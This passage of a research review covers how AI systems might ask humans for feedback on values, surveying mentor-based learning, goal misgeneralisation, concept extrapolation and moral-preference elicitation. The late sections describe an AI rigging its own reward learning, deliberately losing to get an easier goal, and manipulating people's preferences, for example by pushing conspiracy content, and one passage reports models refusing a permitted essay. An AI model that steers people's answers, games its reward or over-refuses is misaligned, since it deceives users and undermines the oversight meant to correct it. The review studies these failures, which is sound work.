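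The number of questions the agent has to ask depends on *n*, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem limits the number of questions over *T* steps to *T* to the power of (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Over a million steps, the limit is 100,000 questions if *n* is 1 but about 720,000 if *n* is 10. An agent might ask fewer questions than these limits allow, but they guarantee almost no reduction for a language model that represents each situation with thousands of numbers.

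The theorem also depends on a good mentor, because the agent becomes only about as safe as the person it consults. And it needs a measure of distance between situations that reflects what matters. A figure with no brain may look almost exactly like a happy person. If the distance depends on appearance, the agent will treat the figure as familiar and won't ask the mentor. Local generalisation fails here because two situations that seem nearly identical call for very different actions.

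Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. They illustrate the need for a mentor with an agent that must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't test either action without risking permanently low reward. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the average reward of an agent with a mentor approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help approaches zero. Progress can again be extremely slow, since in ten dimensions halving the guaranteed gap in average reward takes about four million times as many steps.

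### An agent that did not represent the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested a similar idea in CoinRun, the game behind the coin example. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor and chose the first agent's next move whenever it asked for help. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

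They first had the agent ask when it was unsure which move to make. They tried five measures of this uncertainty, including the entropy of the agent's choice and the probability of its favourite move. All five helped the agent reach the coin more often than it did alone, even when it rarely asked, and they did not differ significantly. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of the level.

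The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns the pattern of the training observations and scores new ones by their distance from it. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when given the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal representation of the image, but there was no sign that it was responding to the coin.

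Asking for help at random beat every method based on uncertainty about moves and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests came throughout the level, so the mentor could often help before the agent passed the coin.

To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. One received the raw image and the other received only the first agent's internal representation. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor playing alone. The image controller called the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and 0% when it was not. The representation controller called the mentor on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where the coin often was.

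Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation did not include the coin. In training, the agent could earn its reward by moving right, so it never needed to represent the coin. Better measures of its uncertainty would not have fixed this, because nothing in its internal state distinguished a misplaced coin from an ordinary stretch of the level. An agent can even ignore evidence that it does observe. In a Google DeepMind example (2022), an agent that should have visited spheres in the correct order kept following a guide that visited them in the wrong order, although it could observe its negative reward.

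A pretrained language model almost certainly represents coins, brains and honesty in some form, so it may be less likely to have this blind spot. It could still fail to connect a feature it represents with the values it has learned.

Random asking worked well, which suggests that some of the questions put to humans should be about randomly chosen cases. Whether this helps depends on how common the error is. If the system misjudges 1% of cases, 100 random questions have a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged case. If it misjudges one case in 100,000, as on the bad days in Christiano's problem, the chance is 0.1%.

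### Building a rival explanation

Developers can also train a model to produce a second explanation of its data, even if it is confident in the first. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates its method with a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could sort these pictures perfectly by animal or by background. One label on a picture of a cow in the desert would settle which to use, but the classifier needs both explanations to detect that the picture is ambiguous.

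Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will operate, and training penalises each pair of heads for the mutual information between their predictions:

$$I(\hat y_i, \hat y_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)$$

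The mutual information between two heads' predictions is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could rely on the same feature as another and always give the opposite answer. After training, a person labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most right.

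Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds in which every waterbird in the training data appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using a person's labels to choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, whereas DivDis scored 82.4%. The two networks in the ordinary ensemble had apparently learned much the same shortcut, so there was no good alternative to choose. Any method that looks for disagreement within an ordinary ensemble could have the same problem, and most of those tested on robots and language models work this way.

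On tasks like this one, DivDis also did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128. It was less successful on a standard version of the task using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, scoring 55.0% on the group where it did worst. Three earlier methods scored between 64% and 81% when the researchers tuned them using labels for the groups, but 24% to 41% without those labels.

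Unlike Trinh and colleagues' agent, DivDis had unlabelled examples of the unusual cases. Lee and colleagues point out that the method also relies on these examples to determine which differences between explanations matter. If none of them showed a cow away from grass, training would not push the heads to separate the animal from the background. There must also be enough heads, since two can't represent five plausible values. If neither head has learned the right value, the person's labels can only be used to choose the less harmful mistake.

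### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong developed a similar approach, called concept extrapolation, at the company Aligned AI (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). It means taking the concepts an agent learned in training and extending them safely to new environments. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the old story about tanks with real pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones. Their classifier separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness but failed on less biased pictures. Their algorithm then found a second explanation of the labels, and a person could identify the right one from the two pictures on which the explanations disagreed most.

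The deeper explanation of the training data is not always the one the developer intended. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses faces with the words "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. A system trained on pictures in which the words match the expressions could be learning to recognise emotions or to read text, and the developer may have wanted either. The system should therefore produce both explanations and ask about a picture in which the word and the expression conflict.

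*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to the coin game. Their agent, ACE, trained on levels with the coin at the far right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. From these it produced two possible reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person saw an example of what each reward function rated highly and picked the right one. The researchers then tested several agents on 50,000 new levels.

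| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent did little better than random moves to the right. One yes-or-no answer let ACE choose the correct goal, and it then turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored. But half of ACE's improvement over standard training came before anybody answered, because it could pursue both goals at once. The answer added about 6 percentage points. It would help more when the goals conflict, as when a system must choose between honesty and kindness.

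Relying on a single answer is also risky, since one mistaken choice would have given the agent the wrong goal. The result is hard to build on because ACE is proprietary, so the paper does not explain how ACE produces the two reward functions. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he saw good progress with half as many unlabelled examples, and that the company aimed for the system to need none.

### Armstrong's plan for value generalisation

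In 2026, Armstrong returned to the subject in *Value Generalisation Program*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum that proposes a research programme or a company. He argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Scientists could drop vitalism when it stopped being useful, but a system that should prevent suffering can't drop the concept of suffering when its model of the world changes. It has to work out what the concept now covers, and it can't do that from observation alone.

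*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) sets out Armstrong's three-part plan. A system should recognise when a situation differs from its training in a way that matters for values, work out which concepts apply, and then make a decision it can revise after outside feedback. The first step alone would be useful, because the system could stop and ask a person. Better choices of concepts would make its questions clearer, and Armstrong expects it to need to ask fewer as it learns.

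The qualification about values matters because almost every situation is new in some respect, and a system that asked about all of them would be no better than Soares's imaginary system with its questions about wind. Deep SVDD had the same difficulty in CoinRun, where it could detect unusual images but could not identify the coin as the part that mattered.

Armstrong illustrates the second part of the plan with a test of Claude Fable 5. He described a man holding "one of his fellows" by the neck and arguing that this small, pale and slightly stupid creature was not really human. Armstrong meant the creature to be a chicken, as in the story of Diogenes mocking Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. Claude recognised the story but never questioned whether the creature was a person. This is weak evidence of a general failing, because it is a single prompt and "fellow" usually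 does mean a person. But it illustrates an error that no analysis of the moral question would reveal, because Claude had already taken the creature to be a person.

Armstrong believes that current language models lack the human ability to generalise, but his plan does not depend on this. If AI systems acquire that ability, he thinks the work becomes more urgent, because a system could understand what people would want without adopting it as a goal. He also warns that methods for extending values would probably make AI systems more capable in general, and he prefers a company for this work partly because it could keep dangerous results private. Keeping results private would make it harder for other researchers to check whether the methods find the errors that matter. They already can't check this for ACE.

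## Which future questions should count, and can people answer them now?

A system that could find its own blind spots would still need a way to identify which ones matter. EPIG uses the target distribution to do this. In most experiments so far, researchers had examples from that distribution, such as test images or comments from a second forum. Nobody has a sample of the moral decisions an AI system will face in five years, so a developer has to build the list of future questions from something else.

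### Building the list

The easiest way to predict future questions is to use the system's own record. The email assistant could treat last month's messages as a forecast of next month's. That works for common questions but fails for new ones, since an assistant that has just gained access to hospital records has no history of hospital decisions. How often a question appears in the record also depends on the system's present values. If an assistant refuses to help with layoffs, people stop asking it about them, and the subject soon hardly appears in its record.

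A developer can also generate questions from conflicts between principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and, for each pair, had three models write a user request that would force an assistant to trade one value against the other. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats that promises the company's board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After adding versions in which the user favours one of the two values, they had over 410,000 requests.

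Zhang and colleagues then gave the requests to twelve models and scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6. They measured disagreement by the larger of the two values' standard deviations. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. To find out why, the researchers checked five OpenAI models' responses against OpenAI's published specification, using three models as judges, including one of the five. The judges faulted all five responses in 1.1% of randomly chosen cases, but in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed most. In many of these cases, the specification's principles contradicted each other or allowed several readings, and a system most needs human judgement where that happens.

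Disagreement between models doesn't reveal the questions they all get wrong in the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view on request. The judges were also unreliable, since any two agreed only about 70% of the time.

A generated list of conflicts can include only the values it starts from. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, so 150,000 draws cover less than 3% of them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses a much shorter list, the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and tests 12 of the 45 possible pairs. Honesty is not one of the ten, so a choice between a false excuse and an awkward truth would have to be listed under a different value.

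Filters remove further cases. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) keeps a scenario only if model judges find a real conflict with two comparably defensible sides. That suits a study of hard choices, but it would discard a safety test that the system fails even though the right answer is obvious. Zhang and colleagues lost many scenarios about biological and chemical dangers because the models refused to write them, so the generated list was thin in an area where mistakes could do great harm.

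People can draw up the list instead, as researchers based mainly at Duke University had to do when they studied how the public would allocate donated kidneys. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) described patients by four features in one experiment and five in the next, and only the years of life gained from a transplant appeared in both. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used eight features, after reviewing medical practice and earlier research. People who know a field can name considerations that appear in no record, though they may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, as Soares feared with the animatronic figure.

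### Stakes, and who decides them

Frequency alone would fill the list with trivial questions, so a developer will want to weight each later question by the cost of getting it wrong:

$$\text{weight}(x_*) \propto f(x_*)\,L(x_*)$$

Here *f* is how often the question arises and *L* is the loss from misjudging it. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a decision where a mistake causes a loss of 100,000, and a mistake on any other question causes a loss of 1. The rare questions then account for 91% of the total weight. But if the system estimates its scores from 500 later questions drawn by frequency, the sample has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The system should instead draw questions in proportion to their weight.

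Assigning a loss to each mistake is itself a value judgement. Suppose a mistake about privacy has a loss of 1,000 if privacy matters a great deal and 1 if it hardly matters, while a mistake about politeness has a loss of 50 either way. If both kinds of question are equally common, a system that gives privacy a 10% chance of mattering a great deal calculates an expected loss of about 101 for a privacy mistake and ranks privacy above politeness. A system that gives it a 1% chance calculates about 11 and ranks politeness higher. If privacy does matter a great deal, the second system is less likely to ask for feedback on it, even though it needs the correction more.

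The methods for building the list are circular in the same way. Zhang and colleagues drew their values from Claude's conversations, so a value that Claude never expressed could not appear in any pair. A developer who used their scenarios as the target distribution for Claude would test it mostly on values it already expresses.

People could weight the losses directly by judging which of two mistakes would be worse. This moves the circularity outside the system, but the people who set the weights then decide what the system learns about. Rough weights are often good enough, as they were in the wind and brain examples. Precision matters more in a choice between honesty and kindness, where the scores may be close.

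### When the answers will not hold still

The scores also rely on today's answers reflecting something lasting about the people who give them. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues urged caution about active learning for moral preferences and identified three assumptions behind it. People's preferences must stay the same while the system asks its questions, the hypothesis class (the set of models the system considers) must include one close to how people decide, and their answers must not be too noisy.

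Keswani and colleagues simulated people who broke each assumption. Most of them ranked options by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers compared random questions with two active methods, BALD and a rule that picks the comparison closest to the learner's current decision boundary. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each condition.

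In the tests of stability, each person's preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Both active methods were more accurate than random questions before the change. With five features and an early change, BALD recovered quickly. If the person now considered only the most important feature, BALD was again more accurate than random questions within about ten comparisons. With ten features and a later change, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the run, and sometimes did worse. An active learner uses old answers to choose new questions, so answers that no longer hold lead it to choose the wrong ones.

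The advantage also shrank when the learner had the wrong model of how people decide. Keswani and colleagues tested the methods on people who decided by if-then rules, people for whom one feature changed the importance of another, and people who used features that the learner was not given. The last case arises when whoever draws up the list leaves something out. The more features were missing, the less the active methods gained over random questions.

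BALD kept its lead when the noise came mainly from people being inconsistent about options they valued almost equally. But when the weights varied from one question to the next, at almost every noise level neither active method had an advantage.

Real people seem to show both patterns. Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger experiment, with 52 usable participants, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer (on one comparison, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1), so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. People were also less consistent when the two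 patients had similar scores in a model fitted to all of their choices, which fits the milder kind of noise.

However, the researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. Fitting a model to only 60 answers causes some of the mismatch, but models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule matched on 89%. How people decide therefore seems to vary from day to day, and this kind of noise removed active learning's advantage in the simulations.

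*Moral Change or Noise?* repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models made more errors when predicting the least stable participants, and those errors grew over time. Some participants had begun to consider fewer features, while others changed in no clear pattern. A system should probably accept a changed answer if the person has reconsidered, but not if they are just tired, and the choice between two patients alone does not show which has happened.

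Because of this instability, an active learner needs more questions to get the same information. If the system assigns equal probability to both answers, a perfectly reliable answer provides 1 bit of information, while one that matches the person's settled view 86% of the time provides 0.42 bits. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises the reliability to 95%, provided that the lapses are independent. Active learners tend to choose controversial comparisons, so they will face this problem more often than a learner that asks at random.

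Neither kidney study tested whether the order of the questions affects the answers. This matters because an active learner chooses the order itself. The researchers did vary the layout of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to recognise a repeated comparison.

### Cases that change the concepts

Even stable answers may not extend to very unfamiliar cases. In the short post *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Miles argues that people revise their concepts when they meet such cases, and that their values affect how they revise them.

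Miles is responding to a research programme called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to make an AI report truthfully what it knows. Part of ELK's appeal is that the AI would need to learn only human concepts, not human values. It would answer factual questions about a proposed plan, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. Miles objects that some plans will lead to situations where the concepts no longer clearly apply. People will then have to decide what "the diamond" or "on the pedestal" should mean, partly based on what they want the concept for. A dataset of purely factual answers doesn't record those wants, so it cannot determine the new meaning.

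The definition of death is a real example. Once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead. A complete record of how people had used the word "dead" until then would not have settled the question. Their answer depended partly on what they wanted to protect and what they thought should follow from a death.

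Miles states the claim without proving it, and some revisions depend mostly on facts, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. The objection is also aimed at systems that learn only from factual questions. A system that asks about values collects some of the missing evidence, but people also answer those questions using their present concepts. If the system asks today whether a person without a brain deserves protection, it learns how people apply a concept of "person" that they have never had to use in such a case.

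### What to ask when people cannot answer

The system could ask about nearer cases that people can judge now, then extend their answers to later cases itself. This suits active learning best because the answers are quick and easy to score. But, like the system that could ask only about emails, it will remain uncertain about a later case that depends on something no nearer case contains.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify another limit, which is that separate comparisons can miss priorities about a whole pattern of decisions. Suppose that 30% of the patients waiting for a kidney belong to a minority, and somebody wants 30% of the kidneys to go to minority patients. This person may have no preference between two patients, one from each group, who are otherwise alike. Somebody who doesn't care about the groups may have no preference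 either. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from separate comparisons, even if the learner knows that they might exist.

They also study people whose priorities conflict. Someone who wants both to save as many lives as possible and to protect their family may have no answer when a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand strangers or their mother. Forcing them to choose can produce an arbitrary answer, which the learner then treats as evidence. In simulations where BALD chose the questions, letting people say they were undecided often reduced the number of questions needed. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that there are strong considerations on both sides or none on either.

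The system could instead ask for reasons and principles. Flanigan and Si suggest that people state their priorities directly, in text or in answers to structured questions, so that the system can use those priorities to interpret their comparisons. The person who wants a proportional share of kidneys could say so in one sentence. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes asking which option people prefer in light of a particular argument, because quick answers may reflect bias or missing knowledge. The paper's main proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which argued better. This could help people judge questions they could not have analysed alone. The paper warns that debate could also make a biased person's judgments worse, because the best way to win would be to appeal to the bias.

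A principle covers more cases than a verdict on a single case, but people state principles without foreseeing all of their consequences. If a system learned "save the most lives" from somebody's own words, it would still need to ask whether that person would apply the principle when it meant letting their mother die.

The remaining option is to ask how people would want a question settled. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* discusses defining the right answer as the one people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding their biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. According to the paper, the idea is probably not well defined for real people, and some disagreements would likely survive any amount of reflection. In those cases, it recommends acting in a way that is reasonable on every view, or delaying while people deliberate.

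People can often answer a question about procedure when they can't answer the case itself. Few people have a considered view on whether an exact copy of a person's mind should get its own vote, but many could say whether they would leave that to a court, a legislature or a referendum. Their answer may score low on EPIG, since it barely reduces uncertainty about the final verdict, but its expected value of information may be high, because the system learns whom to consult before acting. Asking about procedure fails when there is no time to consult anyone, and people may disagree about procedures as well.

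Which of these to use depends on how unfamiliar the later case is. Asking about nearer cases should be enough when the concepts clearly still apply. Asking for reasons helps when several principles fit the same verdicts. When the concepts may change, as in Miles's argument, asking about procedure is safer because it leaves the revision to the people who will have to make it.

### Predicted answers and real ones

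If an AI can already predict what people will say, asking them may waste their time. Every information score in the earlier formulas is zero for a question whose answer is certain. Such prediction is plausible. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) cites a study in which a language model's moral judgements correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements.

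A model's answers can correlate highly with people's on familiar cases and still be far off on new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found the same close match on 30 known moral scenarios, then changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, mostly rated the two campaigns as equally moral. Current models are far stronger than those two, so today's error rate is probably lower. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) also reports a more favourable result, that some models approximated the spread of human answers when researchers designed the prompts carefully.

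Two papers from 2026 still find differences between models' judgements and people's. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* reports that models reliably simulated some stages of people's reasoning about healthcare but differed systematically from people on the decisions with serious consequences. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* found that models could judge a whistleblower's character much as people did while attributing different motives. Their verdicts may therefore differ from people's when the motive changes.

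Predictions can also be too extreme. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models tend to express almost deterministic preferences, while people's preferences are more graded. If 60% of people would choose one of two options and the model predicts 95%, the entropy of its prediction is 0.29 bits instead of 0.97. The system would treat the question as nearly settled and leave out most of the 40% who would choose the other option.

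Supporters of prediction can fairly reply that these are faults in particular models, which better models will correct. Miles's argument does not rule this out, since a system that understood people's values well enough might predict how they would revise their concepts. But developers can only tell whether a predictor has become that good by checking its predictions against people's real answers. If people answered 300 randomly chosen questions and the predictor got every one right, a developer could be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 1%. The sample would have to come from the target distribution, because success on ordinary emails is weak evidence of success on medical reports.

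Even if an AI system could predict people's answers accurately, it would sometimes still have reason to ask. A patient would expect a doctor to ask before operating, even if the doctor could predict the answer perfectly. But most training questions don't involve consent, so it makes sense to use predictions where tests show they are reliable and save human attention for the rest.

### Whose answers to collect

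Predictions are more reliable for some people than for others. Delphi's judgements came mostly from educated people in the United States, so a model trained on them may predict other people's answers less well. A system that can ask only a limited number of questions therefore has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, developed a method for dividing the questions. A small model predicts how each person would choose between pairs of responses. Three larger models estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be, and the system asks for real answers where they would do the most good. The value of asking person *i* about pair *j* is approximately

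$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,\big(U_i + \varepsilon\big)^{\rho - 1}$$

Here *s* is the expected error that the answer would remove, *M* is the number of pairs per person, *w* is the priority that the developer gives the person, and *U* measures how accurately the training data already represent that person. The constant *ε* was 0.5 in the experiments. If *ρ* is 1, the last factor disappears and only the error and the priority count. A lower *ρ* gives more weight to people whom the data represent badly. When *ρ* is −5, an improvement for a person with a *U* of 0.75 counts about twice as much as the same improvement for a person with a *U* of 0.90.

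Ding and colleagues tested the method on simulated people from four world regions, with real answers available for 20% of the comparisons. For the African group, the average *U* was 82% with no questions, 86% with random questions and 90% with questions chosen by the method. They then doubled the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the people. With *ρ* at 1, that tenth received over a third of the questions and gained 9 to 10 percentage points, while others lost accuracy. Keeping the doubled priority but setting *ρ* to −5 reduced the gain to about 4 points, and the population as a whole lost no more than 0.2 points.

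They also trained language models on the resulting data, using predictions for the other 80% of the comparisons. The models' average improvement was 75% to 86% of what real answers to every comparison would have brought. Asking about the least certain predictions instead, with the same priorities, achieved 40% to 49%. The priorities had little effect at this stage. In two regions, changing them moved each measure by at most 0.13 points, whereas the method's lead over random questions was at least 0.37. Who sets the priorities may therefore matter less than some people fear, but the preferences were synthetic. Real groups may differ in ways that the larger models also fail to predict, and the system would then underestimate how much it needed to ask them.

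It might seem obvious that a system should otherwise ask whoever makes the fewest mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that this is often wrong. They extend the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality parameter *β* for each teacher:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A teacher with a very high *β* almost always picks the better option, so a system can learn from the answers which option is better but not by how much. A teacher with a *β* of 1 picks the better option 62% of the time when it leads by 0.5 and 95% of the time when it leads by 3, so the system can estimate the size of the difference from how often this teacher makes mistakes. It needs that size to weigh one value against another, such as a small gain in honesty against a large loss in kindness.

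Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers whose rationality, *β*, was between 0 and 4. The teachers compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Over 100 questions, choosing the most informative teacher each time worked better than always asking the most rational one. The system began with highly rational teachers to learn which features were good or bad, then moved to less rational ones as it refined the features' weights.

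The result holds only if each teacher's *β* is known and all the teachers share the same values. Suppose half of a population strongly prefers honesty to kindness and the other half strongly prefers the reverse. If the system pools their answers, the even split will lead it to conclude wrongly that everyone values the two about equally. To distinguish disagreement from error, it has to record who gave each answer and repeat some questions to the same people.

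## Could a system that picks its questions steer the answers?

Recording who gave each answer helps a system interpret what people say, but not if the system has already influenced what they say. An agent whose reward depends on the values it learns may look for the answer that is easiest to satisfy. The questions may also change people's minds, intentionally or not. A system that already has unwanted values may avoid the questions that would correct them.

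### Learning the easier answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while already acting on it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because her answer leads to a reward of 10 and his to only 1.

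Now suppose the child loses 1 by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. It accepts a guaranteed loss by both standards to end up with the one that is easier to meet.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Let *h* be the complete record of what the agent does and observes, *π* its policy and *R* a reward function. The process is unriggable if

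$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

is the same for every policy, from any point in the interaction onwards. With two careers, this means that the chance of learning "banker" must be the same whatever the child does. In the example it is 100% if the child asks the mother and 0% if it asks the father.

A process is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition, that the right reward function depends only on facts the agent cannot change:

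$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here *μ* is a possible world, and the record *h* is only evidence about which world is real. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals what both think, and the process is uninfluenceable.

A chess example shows why the weaker condition is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

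### What the remedy costs

Armstrong and colleagues propose using the answer people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written.

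The test of the remedy used a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent to ask a question and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as the right one.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
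| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then collect the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and collect the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps asking a question it already knows the answer to, because only a spoken answer counts. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent would give it the harder goal. In the third, it asks the parent who is easier to consult, even though the parents disagree half the time.

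The remedy requires somebody to decide in advance whose answer counts and how the agent would have asked for it. The agent must also predict an answer that people may never give, which was easy on the grid but would be hard for a new moral question. People also lose some freedom to change their minds about the procedure, because Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. That loss is serious if, as Miles argues, people have to revise their concepts when unfamiliar cases arise.

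Most of the active-learning systems described so far have no incentive to steer the answers they get, because a fixed formula picks the pairs and isn't rewarded for how well the model later scores. An agent could have that incentive if it asks questions during a long task and is rewarded for satisfying the answers. It might learn to ask "Is a rough draft enough?" when a busy person is likely to say yes.

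### Questions that change people's minds

The definition of an uninfluenceable process assumes that there are fixed facts about what people value. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person's preferences at time *t* depend on a mental state *θ*ₜ, which the AI's actions can change. Many systems, including recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, in effect maximise

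$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

which judges each action *a*ₜ by the preferences the person has at that moment.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first showing, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing counts as +100. From the third step onwards, showing him the material gives the higher total, although the original Bob never wanted to see it. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of these problems, that if changing the person leads to a higher average reward, doing so is always the best policy over a long enough period.

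Planning several questions ahead can be much more useful than choosing each question separately, as the wind-and-brains example showed, but it also gives a system more opportunities to change the person it is asking. Looking only one step ahead reduces these opportunities but does not remove them. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead is more likely to choose it.

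Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find a fault in each. Using a person's final preferences leaves the system free to change them. Using the initial ones can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Using the preferences people would have had without the AI resembles the remedy for rigging, but it sacrifices the chance to help people improve their values beyond what they would have managed alone. The most cautious option lets the system influence people only if they would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could end up with. In the example with Bob, this permits only doing nothing.

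They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. A question about a brainless figure might lead somebody to think carefully about consciousness for the first time, or it might push them towards a view they would reject after more thought. An acquisition function registers the same change of answer in both cases.

### How easily moral answers move

Recent experiments show that talking to an AI can substantially change people's moral judgements. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared people who talked to a model programmed with deontological principles, which put duties and rules first, with those who talked to a utilitarian model and with a control group. The deontological model strengthened people's deontological inclinations by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group and weakened their utilitarian ones by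 0.75. The utilitarian model strengthened utilitarian inclinations by 0.67 but did not significantly change deontological ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a shift of 0.77 puts the average person in the deontological group above 78% of the control group.

Arguments can also reverse individual judgements. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested younger and older adults on trolley dilemmas, and more than 30% of participants completely reversed a judgement after reading a model's counterargument. The experiment did not include counterarguments from people, so it can't show that an AI's arguments are more persuasive than a person's. Some participants might also have changed their answers without reading any argument, as people in the kidney studies did.

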